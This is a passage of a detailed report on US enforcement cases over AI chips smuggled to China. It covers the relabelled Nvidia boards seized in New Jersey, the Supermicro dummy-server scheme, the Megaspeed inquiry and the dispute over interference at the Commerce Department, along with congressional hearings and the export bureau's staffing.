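O'Neill's affidavit explains who had sent them. In April, Gong had allegedly added the engineer to a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Members asked for measurements so that new labels would cover both the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. On 29 April, Gong announced a job of 60 units, apparently GPU baseboards, and that evening a member reported that all 60 were finished. Agents reached the warehouse two weeks later, by which time those boards had probably gone.

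The engineer told agents that he had relabelled goods for Gong four or five times. He said Gong had never told him why, though he suspected that "it was not a good thing". Agents had arrested him on 29 May for entering the country illegally, so if he testified, a defence lawyer could suggest that he had told them what they wanted to hear. But the group chat supports much of his account.

#### What the labels revealed about older exports

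Agents could also use the fake labels to search the government's export database. They looked up the New York shipping firm that was due to receive the pallets and found that since 12 March it had been declaring "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards". In its filings, the firm stated that no licence was required, left the ECCN blank and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport.

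Agents went to the address of the declared exporter, a Colorado company, and found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. The contact on its shipping documents worked for a Chinese technology company linked to the Hong Kong logistics firm behind the purchases. A bill of lading from March also showed 23 "Sandkyan" adapter groups going to the Hong Kong firm. Agents believe these were Nvidia GPUs because the papers used the same false description. The inference is reasonable, but nobody in the US government saw inside those boxes.

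#### The $1 million payment

On 13 May the undercover agent and a colleague returned to the New Jersey warehouse, and agents removed the equipment without announcing that the government had taken it. The people waiting for it in New York concluded that the undercover agent had stolen it. Members of another group chat pressed the engineer for surveillance footage, licence plates and the drivers' names.

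A week later the logistics company's representative put the undercover agent in touch with a man who spoke for the owners. The man offered $1 million for the goods, about 3 percent of their value, but wanted them inspected first. He also asked the agent to write a fictitious invoice so that a US company could justify the payment.

Yuan allegedly joined the scheme on 21 May. Executives at his company's Chinese parent brought him into a group chat about recovering the equipment, and he found six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees. One of the Chinese participants asked him to make sure that the inspectors did not mention China or say where the goods were going, and Yuan replied, "Alright".

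The inspectors came on 27 May with an inventory and photographs of the altered boards. Undercover agents watched them open and count every box. The owners' side then wired $1 million to a Houston bank account that the government had set up.

The list the inspectors carried can be set beside the one BIS made of the same goods:

| Inspectors' list | BIS's list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
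| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 Nvidia baseboards of unknown model |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes of ten H200 units |
| 2 servers and 29 motherboards | 31 Supermicro servers |

Each list has 179 entries. BIS could not identify 23 of the boards because their labels had been altered, but the owners' list suggests that they were A100s. The owners had sent people to check the goods, which gave the government a description of what was under the labels.

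#### The two removals

Fox describes agents taking the equipment on 13 May and again on 28 May, when three lorries arrived to collect it. The second time, agents formally detained the goods and moved them to a government storage facility. The two accounts are consistent if the first removal was secret and the second was open. A memo that circulated among the alleged conspirators in June supports this reading. It recorded that the goods moved from one New Jersey warehouse to another on 15 May and that BIS detained them on 28 May.

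Fox valued the detained equipment at about $30.3 million. On 3 June, three weeks after the first removal, BIS sent written notice of the detention to a lawyer who had been waiting outside the warehouse.

After the open detention, one participant told the others, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone." Yuan and his colleagues then discussed what to tell BIS. The June memo presented Yuan's company as the buyer and considered which company should pose as the seller. It said one candidate was a shell that would not withstand a serious BIS inquiry, and suggested building it a simple website as cover. It also said the group had no explanation for 100 H200 cards that belonged to someone else.

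#### The employee who cooperated

Agents had approached one of Yuan's employees, who agreed to help them. On 28 May the employee reported that Nvidia GPUs were in the company's Virginia office. A man from the Chinese side told the employee to cut off the Nvidia labels and put on new ones. Yuan allegedly allowed the removal but did not want the false labels added, because he thought they would look suspicious. The employee gave the old labels to the agents. A package then arrived from Hong Kong with hundreds of "SANDKYAN" labels. They were identical to the labels in New Jersey, which connected the two shipments.

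Fox states that this witness had no criminal record and received no money or leniency. But the witness was applying for permanent residency in the United States, so the defence may ask whether that influenced the decision to help. The photographs, labels and package depend less on the witness's honesty than the witness's own account does.

Agents let a transport company collect the GPUs on 2 June and tracked them to a different New Jersey warehouse. The chips were worth about $663,000, so agents risked far less than they would have by letting the $30 million shipment go. The next day they visited that warehouse. Fox calls the visit an industry outreach, which BIS also uses to explain the export rules. Staff said they handled only imports. The pallet was there, now labelled "Contactor controllers", with papers for a company in Germany. One of the alleged conspirators had registered that company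 at the German consulate in China.

The paperwork changed soon after the visit, apparently because the visit had alarmed someone. By 6 June the same GPUs had a new shipper, a new freight forwarder and a booking on a flight to Taipei two days later. BIS told the forwarder that day that it was detaining the shipment. On 10 June agents opened all 26 boxes and counted 85 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

#### What the operation proves against Yuan and Gong

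Yuan probably could not defeat a conspiracy charge by pointing out that he allegedly joined the plan a week after the government had taken the goods, and so could never have exported them. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), police had seized a truck full of drugs and then arrested the men who came to collect it. The Supreme Court held that a conspiracy does not end automatically because the government has secretly made its aim impossible.

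An entrapment defence also looks weak. According to Fox, the owners' representative offered the money, and Yuan's own colleagues, not agents, recruited him.

Yuan has better arguments about what he knew. On the day of the open detention, he asked what connection the Hong Kong company had to the goods and said that the reply to investigators should be "based on the facts". In June he warned his colleagues that altering the documents would be obvious. A jury could conclude that he was trying to restrain his bosses, or that he had already agreed to hide the Chinese connection and was now worried about being caught. The handling of the 85 GPUs weakens his case, since an executive who thought the shipment was lawful would have had little reason to let anyone cut the labels off.

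The case against Gong depends on why he thought the client wanted new labels. According to O'Neill, Gong organised the work and belonged to a chat described as a label-changing service for the Hong Kong company. But Gong does not say that the boards were going to China in either the chat messages O'Neill quotes or the engineer's account.

#### The state of the Texas case

Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. KEDT (2025) reported that the US attorney in Houston called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reported that he agreed to cooperate, which could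 reduce his sentence, and remained free on bond. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but it is unclear whether the hearing took place. Judges often postpone sentencing for a cooperating defendant until he has testified.

The trial of Yuan and Gong was due to start in Houston on 15 June 2026. On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s, one of the models in the case, to approved customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that records of his discussions might help prove their client's innocence. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to produce internal White House communications and indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

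Hoyt withdrew the demand on the evening of 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The same order delayed the trial without setting a new date. The policy change should not decide the case, because nobody involved had a licence in 2025, but it lets the defence suggest to jurors that the government itself does not consider the chips very dangerous.

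The Justice Department said the operation seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The two New Jersey detentions and the $1 million payment account for about $32 million of that. The Atlanta boards would add almost $6 million at the price Hsu agreed with Lenovo. The remaining $12 million or so must come from seizures that the affidavits do not describe.

### How end-use checks work

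Agents could stage all this in New Jersey because they had a cooperative warehouse, undercover officers and the power to hold the goods. BIS has none of these abroad, where its main tool is the end-use check, a visit to see whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork and whether the buyer is using them as promised. The visit can take place before BIS decides on a licence application (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification).

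Export control officers usually make these visits, but special agents from the United States or other embassy staff sometimes do. None of them can search a building or arrest anyone in another country. The host government has to permit the visit, and the company has to let the visitors in. Some governments want advance notice or send their own officials. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges visits there and accompanies the American officers.

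BIS can penalise a refused check by restricting exports to the foreign company. If it cannot confirm that the company is genuine, it can put the company on the Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that customer and must obtain a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. In October 2022 BIS adopted a timetable for cases where a government blocks a check. After 60 days without a visit, BIS would start adding the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it would start moving the company to the stricter Entity List. The threat matters to a business that wants more American goods, but much less to a front company that has already forwarded its servers to China.

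An officer checking a shipment of AI servers would ideally bring the maker's list of serial numbers and compare it with the labels on the racks. The officer would also ask who uses the machines, whether they are running, and whether the site has enough power and cooling. A contract with a remote customer may matter as much as the hardware, because a Chinese company can use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet.

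A failed check can be a valuable lead, as in the ALX case, but officers cannot always tell what it means, because the buyer may have moved the servers to another site or given BIS an old address. A clean check shows only that objects with the right labels were at the address on the day of the visit. The buyer could ship them to China the following week, and if nobody opened or switched on the machines, the officer may not have seen real servers.

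### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors in New York allege that this happened in the Supermicro case. They say Wally Liaw, the company's Taiwan office manager Steven Chang, and the broker Willy Sun arranged the $2.5 billion in sales to a Southeast Asian company in 2024 and 2025, and that many of the servers went on to China. About $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

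The indictment does not name the buyer. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identified it as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Tom's Hardware reported that investigators had traced servers to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which denies receiving them.

#### Who inspected the servers

At least two groups tried to inspect the servers. One was Supermicro's own compliance staff, who became concerned as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data centre space, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

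In August 2025 the company's auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at dummies, non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors also allege that one auditor was away from the site, enjoying himself at the buyer's expense, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

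The Commerce Department carried out its own post-shipment verification on 19 December. The day before, a camera allegedly recorded Sun and another broker in a warehouse the buyer had rented, unpacking some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and repacking the dummies in Supermicro boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

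The timing suggests that the buyer knew when the officer was coming, which is a common weakness of checks made by appointment. The Justice Department has not, however, explained how the conspirators learned the date.

#### How the deception came to light

The camera footage is the best public evidence of the staging, but the Justice Department does not say whose cameras recorded it, how investigators obtained it, or whether the Commerce officer recognized the dummies during the visit. The indictment came three months after the visit, so investigators had probably been suspicious for some time. BIS agents reportedly took the case to the FBI, and the Justice Department credits both agencies with the investigation.

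The size of the purchases might have exposed the scheme without any inspection. H100 servers cost between about $266,000 and $282,000 each in the Georgia and Earthmade orders, so $2.5 billion would buy roughly 9,000 of them. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 9,000 would need around 90 megawatts before cooling. This estimate is rough because some of the servers had newer B200 chips, which cost more and use more power. But it is close to the 100 megawatts of data centre space that, according to Engadget, US officials say OBON would have needed and did not have. Thailand as a whole had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running.

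Nvidia denies that it should have noticed. A spokesperson told reporters that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity, not a "red flag". New cloud companies often buy equipment before they have anywhere to put it, but that explanation is less convincing when a buyer keeps ordering for more than a year and still has thousands of servers in boxes.

Even if all 2,107 servers the auditors counted had been real, they would have been about a quarter of the estimated total, or perhaps a third if most of the orders were for more expensive models. Some of the others may have been at other sites or arrived later, but an inspector who compared the count with the full sales record would still have wanted to see them.

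#### Pleas and trial dates

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, is free on a $5 million bond and has left Supermicro's board. Tom's Hardware gave 2 November 2026 as his trial date, but EconoTimes reported on 1 December that he is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large and is believed to be in Taiwan.

The March indictment charged each man with three conspiracies: to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun's guilty plea covers a fourth count, conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and will be sentenced on 8 September 2027, four months after Liaw's court date, so he could testify against Liaw before then. Liaw's lawyers would then tell the jury that Sun was lying to shorten his sentence, so prosecutors will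 want messages or payments that directly tie Liaw to the dummies.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the men had deceived the company too. An independent review in August found that current senior managers had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had left by then.

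Authorities in Taiwan have used powers that BIS does not have there. They searched the homes of six people in an investigation of AI chip shipments to China. On 24 August, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had reached China.

### Testing servers instead of counting them

Labels are a poor way to identify a server that may be worth more than $250,000, because someone with a hair dryer can move them to another machine. An inspector can open the case or, better, switch the machine on and use Nvidia's management software to read the serial number stored in the GPU itself. The H100 and later data centre models also contain a unique cryptographic key that software can use to confirm that the chip is genuine.

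Inspectors could detect dummy servers by testing a small random sample. If all 2,107 servers were dummies, switching on one would be enough. If half were dummies, a random sample of ten would include at least one 99.9 percent of the time. If only a tenth were dummies, a random sample of 20 would include at least one about 88 percent of the time. The inspector has to choose the machines, because a host who expects the test can put a few real servers at the front.

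This takes more time than reading stickers. The warehouse needs a suitable power supply, the officer needs technical help, and the buyer has to agree. A buyer with genuine servers might refuse because the machines hold customers' data, but that excuse would be hard to accept if the equipment is supposedly still in its boxes.

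## The Megaspeed investigation and the dispute over interference at Commerce

BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025, six months before the Commerce Department's inspection in the Supermicro case. The Singapore company was developing data centres across Southeast Asia for Chinese clients, including Alibaba. It bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. US authorities suspect that some of the chips went on to China, which Megaspeed denies.

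Selling computing power to Chinese clients is not inherently illegal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, so the suspicion centres on chips that physically went to China. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, Alice Huang, by 5 December 2026. Some current and former officials blame the delay on BIS's leaders and their contacts with Nvidia. The Commerce Department denies interfering.

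### The official account

The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account in a joint statement a week after the New York Times reported that the inquiry had stalled. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) dates the statement to 16 November 2026, while MeriTalk and Commerce's post on X date it to 17 November, so the departments probably released it late on the 16th. They wrote that they don't typically comment on open investigations but wanted to correct "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting" (Department of Commerce, *Press releases*).

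According to the two departments, Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring for diverted semiconductors detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The indirect sales mattered because Nvidia's invoices may not list the server makers' customers. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

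The departments did not explain what the agents found in Singapore or when the Justice Department took over. They cited 17 defendants charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump, but identified none as a Megaspeed defendant, as RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) noted.

In a separate inquiry, Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for playing down her role in the company, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Megaspeed has said that the Singapore investigation ended earlier in 2026 with no action against it. But Singapore's home affairs ministry, which is in a better position to know, said in November that it was still investigating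 Megaspeed and six other people. RedState reported that, according to two people familiar with the case, Washington had given Singapore only limited help in tracing the servers.

### Nvidia's contacts with Commerce

The joint statement leaves out most of what reportedly happened between August and December 2025. During that time Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked Commerce officials about the case, and the bureau's work on it stopped.

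Teter described his part to House lawmakers under oath on 2 December 2026. He had learned from an email that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and two other senior executives had met Alice Huang (no relation) and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. He understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was happening. He talked to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Kessler directed him to the relevant enforcement officials, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority.

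The New York Times had reported much of this on 9 November, in an article excerpted in Drudge Retort's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*. In August 2025 Teter emailed investigators to ask for a meeting. When they declined, he questioned the refusal and cited Kessler's permission. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* reports that some agents feared the contact could taint the case, particularly because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. They forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them within hours to follow the rules.

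Teter's testimony confirms the contact, so the evidence for it no longer depends on anonymous officials. A Commerce official said that Kessler did not order the agents to share information or tell them to meet Nvidia. Both accounts can be true, because Kessler could have told Teter whom to contact without telling the agents how to respond. Kessler's written reply also counts in his favour. But agents come under pressure when a company lawyer tells them that their boss has approved a conversation, even if the boss gives no order.

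A Bloomberg report, carried by the Hindustan Times as *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, made a more serious accusation. In the weeks after Teter's call, BIS staff reportedly had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a requirement that applied to no other company. They were also reportedly told not to mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in messages outside the agency. The sources for these claims were unnamed. A BIS spokesperson replied that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high.

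It would be strange to protect a sensitive case by routing all contact with a company through the one official whose dealings with Nvidia had worried the agents, although a manager might centralise contact for that purpose.

#### Who stopped the inquiry

The Times and Bloomberg both reported that the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work on the Megaspeed investigation in late 2025. Their reports do not support the claim, made in RedState and some other accounts, that Kessler stopped the investigation. The Times did not establish that Nvidia caused the pause.

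The order of events suggests that the Justice Department may have been trying to protect the case. The request to pause came after Commerce officials had discussed Teter's email internally and told other investigative agencies about it. Prosecutors also have ordinary reasons to hold back a parallel civil inquiry, which can reveal their evidence or produce conflicting witness statements. Still, Bloomberg's sources said BIS had enough evidence to act and had made no progress since.

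#### Why Nvidia asked

Nvidia said it talks to officials to answer their questions, pass on information from the field and ask for guidance. Megaspeed was a very large customer, so Nvidia had an ordinary commercial reason to ask about it.

Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang raises the possibility of a personal reason too. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. When asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". Nvidia says Teter did not know of the relationship when he called Kessler.

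Jensen Huang testified on 1 December that he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details, and that he routinely deletes his messages, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Teter's answers contradicted Huang's "in a number of places", Daily Sabah reported in *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*.

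### When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed

The government and Nvidia both date the company's sales block to June 2025. Other evidence is hard to fit with that date.

| Date | What happened | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Nvidia and the joint statement |
| October 2025 | Teter directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed | Teter's testimony, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee summarised it |
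| November 2025 | Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, worth about $787 million | Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg analysed |
| Mid-November 2025 | Nvidia said that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off, and that the answer was no | Nvidia's statement to Bloomberg |

Gioino (2026) reported in *Troubling and potentially telling* that an Nvidia spokesperson described the June decision as "prohibiting any further sales or shipments". This wording makes it less likely that Nvidia stopped only its own sales in June and extended the block in October. Teter also told a White House official in about August 2026 that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. That publicity began in October 2025, when the New York Times revealed the investigation, so this explanation fits Teter's date better than Nvidia's.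 Jensen Huang could not recall why the sales stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Whichever month is right, a block on direct sales alone would not have kept Nvidia's chips from Megaspeed, because it could buy from server makers. Teter testified that Nvidia had blocked Alice Huang's wider network since November, but indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers. The November 2025 imports could have come from a supplier that didn't know about the block, or from an order placed before June.

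#### The missing 50,000 chips

After Teter's first call to Kessler, Nvidia sent inventory checks of Megaspeed's equipment to BIS. Nvidia staff had visited 12 data centres owned by eight companies in three countries. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be.

Bloomberg compared those figures with trade records and found that Nvidia had left out 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. At about $45,000 each, the average price of the GB300s in the November shipment, they would be worth $2.2 billion, though older models would cost less. Nvidia then said it had checked more Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it would not say how many chips it had counted. Two of the eight data centre operators said they did not have Megaspeed's hardware.

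This is stronger evidence than most claims about Commerce, because others can check the trade records. It does not prove that the chips went to China, or that Nvidia misled BIS on purpose. Nvidia may have counted only installed servers. But BIS would have been unwise to rely on the count, since Nvidia had an interest in keeping a customer worth billions. Nvidia's threshold for suspecting smuggling may also have been high. Teter testified that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

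Megaspeed said in November 2026 that inspections by US authorities, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had found no violations. The US government has not published the results of its visit. Jensen Huang testified that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, but acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China by other routes, according to a statement by Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat.

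### The claim that other cases died

In December 2026, CBS News reported wider allegations of interference, based on interviews with four anonymous people who knew about internal decisions at Commerce. One said there had been "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies, and that they were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Jensen Huang. Another said inquiries into some high-volume exporters "just went away". The sources blamed both Kessler and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that he interfered "completely false".

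The figure of 50 or 60 cases comes from one person, and nobody has published a list of them. BIS closes some inquiries because the evidence is poor, so a drop in the number of cases would not prove interference. To test the claim, someone would need to know who closed each case, when, and what reason they recorded.

The sources also said that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. One was the Supermicro case, which "began as an export enforcement case", according to a former law enforcement official. Prosecutors charged three men in that case in March 2026. Agencies often share large smuggling cases, as they did in Texas, so the former official overstated the point in arguing that "you don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up". The FBI's involvement in the Supermicro case is well documented, but the explanation for it comes from anonymous officials.

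Chip prosecutions went ahead under the same leadership, with 17 people charged in other cases. This does not disprove the complaint, because the CBS sources were describing decisions that Commerce, not the Justice Department, made about some of Nvidia's larger customers.

One source told CBS that Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day, but this is weak evidence that they discussed investigations, because they were also discussing chip sales. Teter testified that in early 2026 Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for sales of H200 chips to China. Teter showed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and gathered their edits. At Kessler's request, he then presented the companies' position on a call between US agencies. Kessler was therefore negotiating sales with Nvidia while he oversaw agents who were investigating one of its biggest customers, whose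 own clients included Alibaba.

Four former officials described Kessler as a bottleneck in an earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. "He made everything go through him", one said, even "the most minor things". Some of the same people may have spoken to CBS for both reports, so the second does not necessarily corroborate the first independently. The complaint also suggests a less sinister explanation, that Kessler slowed every kind of decision, not just those about Nvidia. If documents confirm Bloomberg's claim that he treated requests to Nvidia differently, that would count against this explanation.

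### Where officials can slow an inquiry

Agents can request business records without a judge's approval, so no judge would notice if their superiors blocked a request. An agent who needs an under secretary's approval to ask Nvidia which server maker supplied a shipment may wait weeks for a decision. During that time, the buyer can move the servers, and the five-year time limit on the case keeps running. Senior approval can be sensible for some steps, such as a request that might alert a suspect.

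Contacts with companies are harder to control. BIS needs Nvidia's help to trace chips and must discuss licences with it, but agents may also need to find out what Nvidia knew about its customers. Teter reportedly asked Kessler whether BIS had played a part in Alice Huang's detention. Nvidia would have learned something about the state of the inquiry from even a simple answer. An official who handles both licensing and enforcement can reduce this risk by sending questions about a case to the lawyers working on it and keeping a record of the call.

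Commerce can also delay a case by not referring it to prosecutors. Agents can get around this because the FBI can open its own investigation, as the CBS sources say it did. But once the Justice Department takes over, it can ask BIS to stop its own work. A pause without an end date may let a suspected company keep buying chips for a year or more while prosecutors build a criminal case.

BIS could have restricted Megaspeed's purchases during that time without accusing it of a crime. It can send a supplier an "is informed" letter, which tells the supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a named customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. A letter would have been quicker than a public listing and could also have named the subsidiaries, but BIS would have had to send it to the server makers as well as Nvidia.

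### The gap in the Entity List

BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, two weeks after the Times report. The six, which include Speedmatrix, are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. According to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, BIS said the companies posed a significant risk of diverting advanced computing products. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* reported that the listing covers all goods subject to the EAR and that BIS will review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

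Lutnick's department had gone about thirteen and a half months without adding a company to the list before Megaspeed, not the 18 months that CBS News reported in December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which took effect on 8 October 2025, added 26 entities and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. CBS had given the October 2025 date in its November report, in which a former official called the gap the first yearlong one in 18 years. The 18-month figure may be a misreading of those 18 years.

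#### Who decides on a listing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed listed "for months". "But Commerce has the pen", he told CNBC, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026). Bessent was criticising a colleague on the record, so his remarks are better evidence of a dispute than the anonymous accounts.

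The End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs, formally decides by majority vote which companies to list. Its other members are Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to a notice in the Federal Register. A department that loses a vote can appeal to more senior officials and then to the president. If the Treasury took part, it, State and Defense could have outvoted Commerce. But BIS drafts and publishes the rule that puts a listing into effect, so Commerce can still delay a listing that the other departments support. Whether the committee voted on Megaspeed before November 2026 is not public.

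Axios reported that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, and that Lutnick stalled each time. It also reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House on 5 November over Megaspeed's absence from the list, and that Lutnick warned Trump that further controls would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the confrontation took place.

#### Why the list stood still

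Fear of a trade war, rather than favour to Nvidia, could explain the gap. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce at the end of October 2025, three weeks after the last additions. The government also held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT, according to the Reuters report *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026). Trump said on 16 November that Lutnick may have delayed the Megaspeed listing to avoid angering China.

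This is the best explanation for a freeze that affected every company, and it would account for some of the frustration former staff described, but it does not explain the alleged limits on contacting Nvidia. The criminal investigation does not explain the delay either, because BIS listed Megaspeed in November while that investigation was still open.

#### How much the listing does

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect because it lacks a "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend it to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Most of Nvidia's processors are made in Taiwan. But a separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, so the gap mainly affects less powerful chips.

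Megaspeed's suppliers had already needed a licence for the advanced chips since 19 November, under the new rule on Southeast Asia. The listing four days later made licence refusals much more likely. A listing in November 2025, before the $787 million shipment reached Malaysia, would have made a far bigger difference.

### The congressional inquiries

Several committees are now looking into the case. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China questioned Jensen Huang on 1 December and Teter the next day. They also asked Kessler to appear on 3 December, according to CoinGape's *US Secretary Howard Lutnick Agrees to Senate Testimony on Nvidia*, but it is unclear whether he did. A separate group of Democrats is investigating Nvidia's influence over the Commerce inquiry.

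Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro. He also summoned Kessler to testify and requested a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS has sent since January 2025, which would show whether the bureau used that power against other suspected buyers. The most useful records would be the Justice Department's request to pause, with its date and reasons, and any written instruction about contacting Nvidia. The Justice Department may refuse to release its request while its investigation is open.

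Lutnick agreed to testify on 10 December but then withdrew. After Scott threatened to compel him, he offered a closed interview, then accepted a public hearing on 17 December. The committee voted on 3 December to authorise a subpoena if he fails to appear, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. His department says he looks forward to "clearing the air" about BIS's work on chip diversion, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick to testify under oath in Senate probe into Nvidia controversy*. Trump said on 4 December that Lutnick had nothing to hide and called the subpoena vote "somewhat insulting", Fakti.bg's *Lutnick to Face Tough Questioning over Nvidia* reported.

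Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Meeks, who is in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has promised public hearings with administration witnesses, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*.

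## What staff, budget and case results show about enforcement capacity

Megaspeed was one of roughly 3,450 cases that BIS agents had open in mid-2025. The bureau had about 150 special agents with an average of 23 cases each, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Another page of that document lists an average of 26 cases plus 19 leads. FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work typically handle six to ten cases. BIS agents also enforce controls on firearms, aerospace parts and many other goods, so only some of them work on AI chips at any time.

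### Staff and spending

The bureau's enforcement arm has grown since 2024, and the Trump administration wants to more than double it in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement posts | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Officers abroad | 12 (in June 2025) | 25 | 65 |
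| Budget of the whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |

The enforcement figures for 2026 and 2027 come from Kessler's testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

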